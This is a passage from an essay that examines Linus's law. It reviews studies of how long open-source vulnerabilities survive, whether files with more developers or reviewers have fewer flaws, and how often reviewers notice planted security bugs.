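Qu sometimes calls these bugs vulnerabilities, but a "Fixes:" tag can mark any kind of mistake, including a driver that crashes or a setting that doesn't work. The 885 Linux vulnerabilities in the Darmstadt test set, whose origins people had also identified by hand, lasted 1,331 days on average, or 3.6 years. The project's developers and users are much the same in both cases, but ordinary bugs seem to get fixed considerably faster than vulnerabilities, which users are less likely to notice.

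The comparison is rough. The two sets cover different years, and Li, Zhang and colleagues found that a substantial portion of Linux patches lack tags of this kind (*An Investigation of Patch Porting Practices of the Linux Kernel Ecosystem*, 2024). Developers may omit the tag most often when a bug is too old to trace easily, which would make Qu's average too low.

Qu reports in a follow-up post, *Who Writes the Bugs?*, that race conditions, which appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, last more than twice as long as other types of bug. Flaws of this family also had the longest average lifetime in the Darmstadt data for Linux, at 1,905 days, but the differences between types were small enough to be due to chance.

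### The flaws nobody has found yet

All these averages leave out the vulnerabilities that are still in the code. Medical researchers have a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They have standard methods for handling it, which work because the researchers know who the survivors are. Iannone and colleagues used one of these methods, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, but every vulnerability in their data already had a fix, so the estimator could not account for those still in the code.

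Ozment and Schechter faced this problem in *Milk or Wine*, their 2006 study of the OpenBSD operating system. They dated 140 vulnerabilities by hand, all reported between May 1998 and November 2005. Of these, 87 were already in version 2.3, the earliest release they studied. Half of the 87 were reported within 961 days, or 2.6 years, of that release. Ozment and Schechter called this a lower bound because people would go on finding flaws in the same old code after 2005. It is also a lower bound because they counted from the release of version 2.3, and programmers had written the faulty code before then.

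They also estimated how many flaws were left. As people remove flaws from a piece of code, the gaps between new reports should get longer, and a model fitted to those gaps can project how many reports are still to come. Using the only one of seven models that fitted well, they estimated that 67.6% of the flaws had been found. That would mean the original code had about 129 flaws, with about 42 still unreported. Half of the total is about 65, but people had reported only 58 by the middle of the study. At the pace of the second half, reports would have reached the halfway point after about 4.6 years. Counting the unreported flaws therefore raises the median from 2.6 years to roughly 4.6, though this estimate isn't very firm because it depends on a single model.

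To see how large this distortion can get, suppose developers add vulnerabilities to a project at a steady rate for 15 years, and people have the same chance of finding each one every year.

| True average lifetime | Share found after 15 years | Average lifetime of those found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 87% | 1.7 years |
| 4 years | 74% | 2.7 years |
| 10 years | 48% | 3.9 years |
| 20 years | 30% | 4.4 years |

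People search a tenth as effectively in the last row as in the first, but the measured average lifetime is only 2.6 times as long. That average could never exceed five years in a project of this age, even if nobody searched. A measured average of about four years is therefore weak evidence that the true average is close to four. Some real differences between projects may also be larger than the measured differences.

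The same bias affects trends. In the Darmstadt data, the average lifetime of the vulnerabilities fixed in a given year rose by about 43 days per year. Linux, Chromium and the Apache web server showed clear increases, but Firefox did not. Alexopoulos and colleagues preferred the explanation that developers were adding vulnerabilities as fast as ever while the code, and the flaws in it, got older, because the shape of the distribution of lifetimes had hardly changed. The alternative was that developers were fixing vulnerabilities faster than they added new ones, leaving mostly old ones to find.

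Both explanations can hold even if scrutiny has not declined. In the made-up project with a true average of four years, the search never changes. The average age of the flaws that people find still rises by about 39 days a year between the tenth and fifteenth years, because an older project can contain older flaws.

Qu's average bug lifetime depends on which years' fixes are counted. A first sample of about 9,900 bugs gave an average of 2.8 years, according to Pebblebed. FAUN.dev's *There Are Kernel Bugs in Your System That Won't Be Found* explains that this sample contained only fixes made in 2025. In the git records, a bug fixed in 2025 can be 20 years old, but one fixed in 2008 can appear at most about three years old. Averaging over the whole history therefore gives a lower figure of 2.1 years.

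FAUN.dev also reports that developers found 69% of the bugs introduced in 2022 within a year, and takes this as a sign that discovery has sped up. But that figure excludes bugs from 2022 that were still undiscovered in January 2026. If bugs lasted 2.1 years on average and developers found them at a constant rate, they would find 38% in the first year. Counting only the bugs found within three and a half years would raise that share to 47%. Discovery may well have sped up, but excluding undiscovered bugs would produce some of the apparent gain even if it hadn't.

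Ozment and Schechter had firmer evidence of improvement because they followed a fixed body of code. Reports of flaws in the original OpenBSD code fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 2020, added nine years of Firefox data, and concluded that both had become less vulnerable. This fits the idea that continued scrutiny gradually leaves fewer flaws to find in old code, but reports could also have fallen because people lost interest in searching. Ozment and Schechter acknowledged that nobody had recorded how much effort or skill went into the search.

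### Fuzzing left no visible mark on Linux

Around 2016, open-source developers began widely using a new generation of fuzzers, including Google's syzkaller, which tests the Linux kernel. If these tools worked as hoped, vulnerability lifetimes should first have risen as the fuzzers found old flaws, then dropped sharply as they caught new mistakes soon after developers made them.

Alexopoulos and colleagues looked for this pattern in Linux. Fuzzers are best at exposing memory errors, so the team compared the lifetimes of memory-related vulnerabilities with those of all other types between 2011 and 2020. Both groups followed the same rising trend, with no separate surge or drop in either.

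One reason may be that fuzzers keep getting better at reaching old code. Four of the five longest-lived vulnerabilities in the Darmstadt test set were Linux flaws that had lasted about 5,000 days each, and syzkaller had found two of them, both in drivers for USB devices. The researcher Andrey Konovalov reported a batch of USB flaws in 2017 and found another batch when he resumed the work in 2019. A different tool, USBFuzz, later found more in versions of the kernel that people had already fuzzed extensively. If every improvement in the tools leads to a new surge of old flaws, it also delays the expected drop.

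The data also leave out many of the fuzzers' successes. Linux developers have fixed more than 3,000 bugs that syzkaller found, and most never received a CVE, sometimes because the fix came before the next release. A dangerous bug that a fuzzer catches within a week may never be counted, while a 13-year-old flaw that it finds raises the average lifetime. So even if fuzzing shortens lifetimes, studies limited to CVEs are badly suited to showing it.

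### Slow discovery and the number of eyes

A flaw's code lifetime includes both the time people take to find it and the time they take to fix it, but fixing is usually quicker. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues) examined 94 vulnerabilities chosen because more than a year had passed between the first trace of the problem in the project's records and its public disclosure. Even in these slow cases, producing a patch took a median of nine days, while disclosure took a median of 619. The paper also cites a study of JavaScript packages in which developers took a median of 11 days to fix a flaw after someone reported it.

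Raymond could cite this as some support for his claim, since days or weeks is reasonably quick when counted from when somebody notices a problem. The evidence counts against him only if his claim also covers the time before anyone notices. But that period matters most for security, because an attacker who finds the flaw first can use it without anyone knowing. If the many-eyes claim means that open-source communities find most vulnerabilities quickly, it is wrong for the large, well-known projects in these studies.

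The weaker claim, that more people find flaws sooner than fewer people would, is much harder to test with vulnerability lifetimes. An average lifetime of four years might have been eight with half the scrutiny. Testing this would require comparing projects that differ only in how hard people search them for flaws, and the 11 Darmstadt projects differ in many other ways.

Vulnerabilities in tcpdump lasted about four times as long as those in Chromium. Google pays people to secure Chromium, so scrutiny may explain part of the gap. But Chromium is also much younger, first released in 2008, so its flaws have had less time to become very old. How long flaws last also depends on how fast developers replace code. When they rewrite part of a program, they may remove a vulnerability without knowing it was there, and it never gets a CVE. If a project replaces all its code every three years, hardly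 any flaw can last ten years, even if nobody looks for flaws.

Alexopoulos and colleagues measured code age in four projects by checking, on 1 July of each year, how long ago someone had last changed each line. Vulnerability lifetimes followed code age closely. In Firefox, where the code was getting slightly younger, lifetimes fell slightly. The team therefore warned against comparing projects by lifetime alone and suggested comparing the difference or ratio between lifetime and code age. They offered this as a hypothesis and did not test whether either measure tracks security.

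They also found that vulnerable code was younger on average than the rest, and took this as evidence that searching for flaws works, since otherwise the flaws people fix would be as old as the code around them. This is encouraging, but new code may contain more mistakes or get more attention than old code, and either would produce the same difference in age.

Qu's figures avoid some of the differences between projects because all the bugs come from Linux, where the rules are broadly shared. Average lifetimes still ranged from 4.2 years in the drivers for CAN, a network used in cars, to 1.1 years in BPF, a system for running small programs inside the kernel, according to a table quoted on Hacker News. This gap would fit the many-eyes claim, since far fewer people can test car networking than BPF. But BPF in its current form dates only from 2014, so its bugs haven't had time to get as old.

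Iannone and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether vulnerabilities are found sooner when more people look at the code. They compared the lifetimes of vulnerabilities with the number of stars users had given each project on GitHub. The correlation was weak, with popularity accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in the lifetime rankings. They drew no conclusion from it because they had not controlled for other differences between the projects. Stars also measure how many people like a project, which may have little to do with how many read its code.

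Familiarity with the code may matter more than the number of people reading it. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) found in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* that the time from a program's release to the discovery of its first vulnerability depends mainly on how familiar people are with the system. But even people who work on the affected files often miss the flaw. In Iannone and colleagues' data, developers had changed those files a median of nine times before they fixed the vulnerability. In the web server CivetWeb, developers changed one file 1,692 times before removing a flaw that needed only a small correction. The file had over 19,000 lines, so most of them may never have looked at the faulty code.

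## Do files that more developers touch or review have fewer vulnerabilities?

Files in one project share the same rules and core developers, so comparing them avoids some of the problems of comparing tcpdump with Chromium. If the many-eyes claim holds within a project, files that many people work on should have fewer vulnerabilities than similar files that few people work on. Researchers have mostly found that they have more. But files that many developers work on usually differ from the rest in ways that also affect how many flaws they contain and how many get reported.

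### Nine developers or more

In *Secure open source collaboration*, Meneely and Williams (2009) studied the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, an operating system for businesses. They asked whether adding developers keeps improving security, as Linus's law suggests, or whether a project can have "too many cooks in the kitchen".

The kernel's version-control log shows who changed each file and when. Meneely, in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, his 2011 dissertation, describes four measures that they took from such logs:

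- how many developers changed the file
- how many commits they made to it
- how far the file links groups of developers who otherwise work apart
- how far the file's developers were also busy with many other files

Vulnerable files should have had fewer developers than other files if many eyes help, and more if having too many developers does harm.

Meneely and Williams (2008), in *Evaluating a Suite of Developer Activity Metrics as Measures of Security Vulnerabilities*, illustrate the measure of separate groups with six developers. Andy, Kelly and Phil all changed file B. Lucas, Sarah and Ben shared files C, D and E between them. Only file A, which Andy and Lucas both changed, connects the two groups. If we draw a line between any two people who changed the same file, we get two triangles joined by the line from Andy to Lucas. The shortest route between two people runs along that line for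 nine of the 15 possible pairs, whereas the line between Kelly and Phil is on only one shortest route. File A therefore scores high, because it is changed by two groups that don't otherwise work together.

The researchers counted developers over about 16 months before the release and vulnerabilities reported after it, so developers who later fixed a flaw don't inflate the developer count. They called files with no reported vulnerability "neutral", since these might still contain undiscovered flaws.

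Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability as files that fewer developers had changed. *Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software*, a 2022 introduction to the field, cites this figure as a reason to question Linus's law.

Meneely and Williams (2010), in *Strengthening the empirical analysis of the relationship between Linus' Law and software security*, repeated the analysis on PHP and on Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. They also added 18 months of newly discovered kernel vulnerabilities. The dissertation gives the results for all three projects:

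| | Linux kernel | PHP | Wireshark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files studied | 10,454 | 776 | 2,541 |
| Developers | 557 | 84 | 19 |
| Files with a known vulnerability | 284 | 44 | 67 |
| Average developers, neutral files | 2.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average developers, vulnerable files | 5.0 | 6 | 6 |
| Average commits, neutral files | 4.0 | 2 | 4 |
| Average commits, vulnerable files | 14.2 | 18 | 13 |

All four measures were higher for vulnerable files in every project, and chance is unlikely to explain any of the differences. The pattern appeared both in Wireshark, with 19 developers, and in the kernel, with 557. Meneely took the higher developer counts as evidence against Linus's law. He thought the result for separate groups fitted Raymond's reasoning better, since developers who never work together can't pool what they know.

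The well-known 16-fold difference in vulnerability rates applies to very few files. In the updated kernel data, 44.4% of files with nine or more developers had a known vulnerability, about 15 times the 2.9% rate among other files. But those files made up only 9.5% of all vulnerable files. These percentages imply that only about 60 of the kernel's 10,454 files had nine or more developers, and that about 27 of those were vulnerable.

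The cut-off of nine developers was also only an example. With a cut-off of four, 11.2% of the files above it were vulnerable, about eight times the rate below it, and 53% of all vulnerable files were above it. The figures give no reason to think that the risk jumps at the ninth developer.

Meneely suspected that there was a "sweet spot" in the number of developers, because one developer's changes might go unchecked and 200 developers would struggle to coordinate. He noted, however, that no study had looked for a lower limit. His own data show little sign that having too few developers does harm. Nobody changed 3,831 of the kernel's files in the 16 months before release, and only 21 of these (0.5%) were later found to have a vulnerability, compared with 2.7% of the files that developers had changed. Code that nobody has touched for a while may be sound, or people may have searched it less.

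### People who change code and people who read it

Developers who change a file can add flaws as well as find them, unlike people who only read it. The many-eyes claim is about finding flaws, so the number of people who changed a file is a poor measure of how many people examined it. Meneely acknowledged that Linus's law also covers users and testers, and that he had studied only developers.

The amount of change could explain much of the pattern even if the number of people had no effect. Suppose every commit has a 0.6% chance of adding a vulnerability. A file with four commits then has a 2.4% chance of containing at least one, and a file with 33 commits has an 18% chance, even if one person made them all. That is about half the rate in the kernel, where 36% of files with 33 or more commits had a known vulnerability, although many of those vulnerabilities were probably older than the commits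 in the log.

The bigger gap is that, as with the heartbeat code, there is no record of the people who read a file and saw nothing wrong. Researchers can record what individual reviewers read and missed in an experiment, but they mostly can't learn this from logs of ordinary work.

Code review records are better because they name at least some of the people whose job was to read the code. In *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*, Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014) analysed 159,254 code reviews, 185,948 commits and 667 vulnerabilities from Chromium. The vulnerabilities were found after release, so the reviewers had missed them. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the team allowed for file size.

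This is harder for supporters of the many-eyes claim to dismiss, but a file's reviewer count still depends on how often people change it. A file can have 20 reviewers because 20 people read the same change, or because 20 changes had one reviewer each. The many-eyes claim predicts that the first file is safer. The second had 20 opportunities to add a flaw, with only one reviewer checking each change. Developers may also ask more people to review a change when they think it is risky. And reviewers, like users, may leave the careful reading to others.

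Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously reviewed vulnerability fixes. Meneely and colleagues concluded that the main risks were reviewers' lack of security experience and unfamiliarity with their collaborators. In the formula for many readers, this would mean that each reader's chance of noticing a flaw (p) matters more than the number of readers (n).

The result on experience is also only a correlation. Projects may send their riskiest code to people with security experience, but that would make those people's files look worse than average, and they looked better. The correlation could still arise because some of these reviewers had already helped remove vulnerabilities from the same files, leaving fewer to find, or because experienced reviewers belong to teams that write better code.

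### Complexity, importance and reporting

A confounder affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, which makes them correlate even if neither influences the other. File size is an example, because a long file has more room for mistakes and more people have a reason to edit it. In the 2008 kernel data, vulnerable files averaged 676 lines and neutral files averaged 272.

Size doesn't seem to explain everything. Meneely and Williams found that a model using only the log measures caught 71.2% of the vulnerable files, and adding size raised this to just 72.2%. If size were the real cause, adding it should have helped more. Each measure was only weakly correlated with vulnerability. The correlation was 0.14 for the number of developers and 0.11 for size, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

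Of two 500-line files, one may hold a list of error messages while the other decodes data from strangers on the internet. Shin, Meneely and colleagues argued in *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics as Indicators of Software Vulnerabilities* that complex code is harder to understand and test, so developers are more likely to leave mistakes in it. In Firefox and the Red Hat kernel, measures of complexity, recent change and developer activity were all linked to vulnerabilities. A model that combined these measures flagged 10.9% of Firefox's files, which contained 70.8% of its known vulnerabilities. Such a model is useful for deciding which files to check first, whatever caused the vulnerabilities.

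Developer counts may add very little to other measures when predicting ordinary faults. Meneely describes a study in which Weyuker and colleagues ranked the files of a large industrial system by how many faults they expected in each. The top fifth of the files contained 83.9% of the faults when they left out information about developers, and 84.9% when they included it.

Bugs may also increase the number of developers who work on a file, since more people may be needed to fix them. *Assessing Developer Beliefs* (2019) found that more developers were associated with more bugs across a set of GitHub projects. It did not establish whether the many changes caused the bugs or were needed to fix them.

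A hypothetical example shows how counts of known vulnerabilities can mislead. Suppose that having many developers lowers the share of files with a vulnerability from 2% to 1% among simple files, and from 30% to 20% among complex ones. Suppose also that people search files with many developers harder, so they discover the problem in three quarters of the vulnerable ones, but in only a third of the vulnerable files with few developers.

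| Kind of file | Developers | Files | Files with a vulnerability | Files with a known vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | few | 900 | 18 (2%) | 6 (0.67%) |
| Simple | many | 400 | 4 (1%) | 3 (0.75%) |
| Complex | few | 100 | 30 (30%) | 10 (10%) |
| Complex | many | 400 | 80 (20%) | 60 (15%) |
| All | few | 1,000 | 48 (4.8%) | 16 (1.6%) |
| All | many | 800 | 84 (10.5%) | 63 (7.9%) |

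Over the whole project, files with many developers are more than twice as likely as other files to have a vulnerability, because half of them are complex, compared with a tenth of the others. Researchers can see only the known vulnerabilities, and files with many developers are almost five times as likely to have one of those.

Comparing simple files with simple files and complex files with complex ones works if we know about every vulnerability. If we count only the known ones, files with many developers still look worse in both groups, even though they are actually safer. The Chromium study adjusted for size, which partly accounts for complexity but does not account for undiscovered vulnerabilities.

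Extra developers may well do harm, as the correlations in the real studies suggest, especially if they don't know the code. But the same correlations could appear in a project where extra developers help.

### Popular packages have more reported flaws

Whole packages show a similar pattern to files. *The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security* (Ruohonen and Ramadan, 2025) tested whether popular software has more vulnerabilities, using 381,993 open-source PHP packages. It followed up a 2018 study of Java packages, in which Siavvas and colleagues concluded that popularity was not a reliable indicator of security.

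Only 777 of the PHP packages, about 0.2%, had ever had a reported vulnerability. These packages were more popular on average by all six measures, including installations, GitHub stars and the number of other packages that depend on them. They also had more releases.

To see how much popularity adds, Ruohonen and Ramadan trained programs to identify the affected packages. They scored each program by averaging the share of affected packages it caught and the share of unaffected packages it correctly cleared, so guessing would score about 0.5. The best program using only the number of releases scored 0.79, and the best one also using the six popularity measures scored 0.84. Popularity therefore improved the predictions, but much of the predictive information was already in the number of releases, which partly reflects how long developers have been changing a package.

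Even the better program would be a poor guide to individual packages. If it flagged 84% of the packages with a reported vulnerability and 16% of the others, only about 1% of the flagged packages would have one.

The other 381,216 packages are very unlikely to all be free of flaws, and Ruohonen and Ramadan didn't believe they were. They suggested that Linus's law probably has something to do with reporting, since developers may be more likely to review a popular package. *The Corrective Commit Probability Code Quality Metric* (2020) offers a similar explanation for why a higher share of commits fix bugs in projects with very many GitHub stars. Counts of reported flaws can't show whether popular packages get more scrutiny or contain more flaws, perhaps because they do more.

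### Projects with better practices report more vulnerabilities

Projects that show more signs of good security work also tend to have more reported flaws. In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) compared the number of reported vulnerabilities in 2,422 JavaScript and Python packages with the packages' OpenSSF Scorecard marks. Scorecard automatically checks a project's security practices, including code review and whether the project is actively maintained, and gives it an overall mark from 0 to 10.

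They expected packages with higher marks to have fewer vulnerabilities. Instead, each extra point was associated with 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities. A package with a mark of 8 would have about three more than one with a mark of 2, which is a lot when the average package in the data had 2.4. But the marks explained only about 4% of the variation between packages, so they are little help in predicting how many vulnerabilities a particular package has.

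Reviewing code probably doesn't make it less secure. The packages averaged 72 million downloads a year, and the more widely used ones may have had both better practices and more people looking for flaws. Zahan and colleagues suggested this explanation and said they hadn't controlled for popularity. Publishing a security policy, which Scorecard gives credit for, may also raise the count directly, because such a policy usually tells outsiders how to report a vulnerability.

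The good practices may also have come after the vulnerabilities. The marks describe a project's recent practices, while the vulnerabilities had built up over years. A project that introduced code review after a flaw was found would have both a high mark and a high count. The sample also included only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, so it excluded any package whose good practices had prevented vulnerabilities altogether.

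Zahan and colleagues still recommended four practices, including code review, because these were among the most useful for predicting the number of vulnerabilities. This recommendation goes further than their evidence, because a practice can also be a useful predictor when projects that follow it have more reported flaws, as projects with higher overall marks did.

### What a causal test would need

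Following one project over time removes the differences between projects. Meneely and colleagues did this using monthly data on a product at Cisco, a maker of network equipment. Larger teams and steady growth went with better quality in later months, but accelerating growth went with worse quality. This suggests that newcomers may harm quality more than team size does. However, the study measured general quality rather than vulnerabilities, and a company may hire fastest when it is rushing out new features, which could itself lower quality.

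The answer might also differ if studies measured how long flaws last rather than how many there are. *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014) suggested that faults in the kernel's sound code lasted a long time because few people wrote that code. Files with more developers could have more flaws but also have them found faster, since the people who add flaws and the people who find them are often the same.

To show that extra scrutiny reduces vulnerabilities, researchers would need the amount of scrutiny to vary for reasons unrelated to the code. Random assignment is the best way to do this. A large project could review every incoming change as usual and add one extra reader to a randomly chosen half. Complex and simple changes would then be about equally common in both halves, and outsiders would have no reason to search one half harder than the other. Researchers could fairly compare the vulnerabilities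 later reported in each half, though waiting for those reports could take years. Paying one team to search both halves with the same tools would be quicker.

Such a trial would have to be large. The Chromium data contained one known vulnerability for every 239 reviews. If an extra reader halved that rate, researchers would need about 11,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If the extra reader prevented only a quarter of the vulnerabilities, they would need about 52,000 in each group. Chromium is big enough for either trial, but Wireshark, with 6,846 commits in the two years studied, is too small for both.

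A trial like this would test reviewers inside a project. A funder could test outside readers by choosing at random among projects that want a security audit. Ruohonen and Ramadan say some funders choose by popularity instead, in which case researchers could compare packages just above and below the cut-off. If a funder audited the 100 most popular packages, those ranked just inside the top 100 would be much like those just outside it, apart from the audit. The audited packages would probably have more reported vulnerabilities at first, as OpenSSL did after Heartbleed. For a fair comparison, researchers would therefore need to wait a few years, search both groups equally hard, and count the vulnerabilities that remained.

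## How often do people who read code notice its security flaws?

An extra reviewer makes code safer only if they read it attentively and recognise a flaw. Open-source developers spend little of their time on security. In two experiments, most reviewers missed three of four planted flaws when they weren't told to look for security problems.

### About 2% of contributors' time

In a 2020 survey by the Linux Foundation and researchers at Harvard, open-source contributors reported spending an average of 2.27% of their time on security, according to BetaNews' *Open source developers spend less than three percent of their time*. That is about 14 minutes in every ten hours of work. Few wanted to spend much more. Dark Reading's *Open Source Developers Still Not Interested in Secure Coding* quotes a description of security work as a "soul-withering chore".

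Lack of pay can't fully explain the low figure, since just over half of the respondents had jobs that paid them to develop open-source software. The sample may not be typical, though. The Linux Foundation approached contributors to the most widely used projects and also let anyone else take part. AIwire's *Open Source Survey Reviews Project Security and Sustainability Issues* (2020) reports 1,866 responses, but only 1,196 of those respondents answered any question about their contributions, and just over 600 finished the survey.

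The 2.27% figure also doesn't measure how much code people read. The survey report's wording, quoted in the blog post *FOSS Security, and Transparency at the Linux Foundation* (2021), is "responding to security issues". That suggests work on flaws someone has already reported, and may leave out the time developers spend reading each other's changes. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) cites earlier research that puts code review at 10–15% of developers' working hours, or four to six hours in a 40-hour week.

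Reviewers rarely mention security during those hours. A study of Chromium by di Biase and colleagues found that about 1% of review comments concerned security, according to *SeRe* (2026), a paper presenting a collection of security-related reviews. *SecureReviewer* (2025), which describes an AI system for reviewing code, cites a larger study by Yu and colleagues, in which fewer than 1% of 430,000 comments from open-source communities were about security defects. Reviewers who check for security problems and find none may write nothing, so these counts probably understate how often people look.

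Many projects also have nobody whose job is to look for security flaws. Ayala, Tung and Garcia (2024), in *A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers On Vulnerability Management*, cite interviews with 27 maintainers, only five of whom knew of a security role in their project. For their own study, they surveyed 80 maintainers and interviewed 22 of them. All came from projects with at least one published vulnerability, yet some ignored vulnerability reports altogether. When asked what would help, maintainers most often listed help analysing and triaging reports, help setting up security features, and money set aside for security.

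### Four planted flaws

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. The researchers told them the study was about code review and did not mention security until the participants had finished.

Each participant got one of two versions. In the first, the program pasted an employee's ID straight into a database command, an SQL injection flaw of a kind that textbooks routinely cover. In the second, the program accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative one. Both flaws come from using input without checking it, and developers can fix them in much the same way.

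Of the 80 people whose code contained the SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it. Only 14 of the 66 people whose code contained the unchecked number (21%) found it. The team then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people then found the SQL injection and seven found the unchecked number, but the other 60 never found the flaw in their code.

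Participants who missed the unchecked number mostly said they hadn't paid attention or had been concentrating on something else. Eight had mistaken an ordinary bug, also planted by the researchers, for the vulnerability. People who reviewed code often and people who thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code did best. Security courses made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for such habits.

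The unchecked number resembles the length that OpenSSL failed to check in Heartbleed. If each reader of the heartbeat code had a 21% chance of noticing the missing check, three readers would all have missed it about half the time, and ten would have missed it about 9% of the time. The real chance of noticing it was probably lower, because OpenSSL's code was far more convoluted than a self-contained exercise. If only a few people read the change, it is therefore unsurprising that they all missed the flaw.

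### Telling reviewers to look for security problems

Participants in the first experiment had already read the code once when they were warned, so some of the improvement may have come from reading it twice. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) avoided this by randomly assigning 150 new participants to four groups and having each person review the code only once. One group got no special instructions. The other three were told to look for security problems, and two of them also got a checklist.

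The code, a 160-line change that let users register on a website, contained two flaws. It could write sensitive account data, including password details, to a log file when an error occurred. It also scrambled passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. Before the experiment, two professional security engineers had read the code and found both flaws.

The table gives the results of both experiments. In the first two rows, the last column shows how many of the same people had found the flaw by the end of their second look. In the last two rows, it shows the result for a separate group that was told to look for security problems but had no checklist.

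| Planted flaw | Found with no mention of security | Found after a warning or instruction |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 65% (52 of 80) | 81% (65 of 80) |
| Unchecked number | 21% (14 of 66) | 32% (21 of 66) |
| Sensitive data in a log | 3% (1 of 33) | 46% (19 of 41) |
| Outdated password method | 21% (7 of 33) | 61% (25 of 41) |

Braz and colleagues say that the instruction made reviewers eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability, but that figure compares odds, which are the number of detections divided by the number of misses. Taking both flaws together, reviewers without the instruction found 8 out of a possible 66, or 12%, while the three groups with the instruction found 127 out of 234, or 54%. The detection rate was therefore about four and a half times as high with the instruction.

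This is still a large effect for one sentence of instruction. By the formula for independent readers, one reader told to look for security problems is as likely to find the MD5 flaw as a group of about four uninstructed readers, and as likely to find the log flaw as a group of about 20. The second number is very uncertain, because only one uninstructed reader found the log flaw. That person worked at a bank that regularly emailed staff warnings about sensitive data in logs.

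Most people who open a project's code are not looking for security flaws, so they are closer to the group that was not told to look for them. Counting them would greatly overstate the security scrutiny the code gets. A project might gain more by asking one reviewer to concentrate on security than by adding several reviewers without that instruction.

The checklists added no measurable benefit. One had 22 questions, and the other had the seven that applied to this code, including questions that pointed towards the two flaws. Readers who didn't know that MD5 was unsafe couldn't answer the relevant question correctly. One participant with a checklist considered MD5 and decided it was a good choice. A reminder to think about security helps people use what they know, but about four in ten of the instructed reviewers still missed a flaw whose name appeared in the code.

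In some ways, both experiments probably overstate how well reviewers do. The changes were short and contained everything a reader needed to spot the flaws, whereas a real reviewer may have to understand several other files. Only 165 of the 522 people who opened the second experiment's website completed it, and those who did may have been more interested in reviewing than most. On the other hand, participants may have been less careful than real reviewers, because the code wasn't theirs and they had nothing to lose by missing a flaw.

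### Thirty hired reviewers and seven flaws

Finding one flaw in a program is easier than finding all of them, and an attacker may need only one that the reviewers missed. In a study published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to manually review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. The developers knew from the start that they were looking for security flaws.

None of the reviewers found all seven security flaws. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a Berkeley dissertation that includes the study, describes their overall effectiveness as low, with large differences between them. Neither experience nor education was correlated with how well they did.

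The reviewers' low average effectiveness is better evidence of how well individuals review code than the fact that none of them found all seven flaws. If each reviewer had a 50% chance of finding each flaw, independently of the others, only one in 128 would find all seven (0.5⁷), and there would be a 79% chance that none of the 30 did.

The chance that n independent readers between them find all seven flaws is

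P(all seven found) = (1 − (1 − p)^n)^7

if each reader has the same chance p of noticing each flaw. With p = 1/3, it takes 13 readers to reach a 95% chance of finding all seven. With p = 0.1, it takes 47. The hardest flaw matters most. If readers had a one-in-three chance with six of the flaws but only a 1% chance with the seventh, a project would need about 300 readers. These are made-up detection rates, but they show why one careful review can't certify a program as secure. Braz and colleagues cite the 30-reviewer study for the similar point that manual review can be impractical because a single vulnerability may take several reviewers to find.

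Because reviewers differ so much, it also matters which ones a project chooses. Suppose that half of all developers notice 60% of flaws and the other half notice 6%. The chance that at least one of three reviewers notices a given flaw would be 94% if all three came from the better half, but only 17% if they came from the weaker half. However, experience and education, the easiest traits for a project to check, did not identify the better reviewers in this study.

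Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some may have done better simply because they reported more. A project that recruits more readers, or more eager ones, will therefore get more false reports, which open-source maintainers have little time to triage.

### What Chromium OS reviewers caught and missed

Experiments use artificial tasks, but Paul and colleagues studied ordinary code reviews for Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, which requires more than one person to approve every change. They searched 404,878 reviews from 2011 to 2019 for security-related words and checked the results by hand, finding 516 reviews in which someone had caught a security defect. They then traced 239 defects found later back to the changes that had introduced them, and identified 374 reviews in which the reviewers had let a flaw through.

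| Type of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between simultaneous operations | 109 | 13 |
| Wrong calculation, such as of a buffer's size | 65 | 17 |
| Unchecked input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty control over who may do what | 8 | 58 |
| Use of memory or another resource after its release | 3 | 62 |
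| Failure to check that data are authentic | 0 | 13 |

The researchers collected the two groups of reviews separately, so the 516 and 374 in this table don't mean that reviewers catch 58% of flaws. Their search method also affects the comparison between types. The search words included the names of several dangerous functions, which made comments about them easy to find. If a reviewer let through a use of one of these functions and it never caused trouble, nobody would have reported it, and it would be missing from the second column.

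Even so, the differences are too large to dismiss. Reviewers did well with flaws they could recognise from a few lines, such as a call to a dangerous function, but badly when they had to work out how the program would handle strange input or follow a piece of memory through distant parts of the code. *SeRe* reports a similar pattern from Yu and colleagues' work, in which reviewers often flagged race conditions and resource leaks but often missed SQL injection.

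Most people found the SQL injection in the first Braz experiment, but there the user's input and the database command were a few lines apart, in a form that participants recognised from textbooks. In a large project, the input may enter in one file and reach the database through several others. Reviewers often read only the changed lines, so they may never see the input and the command together.

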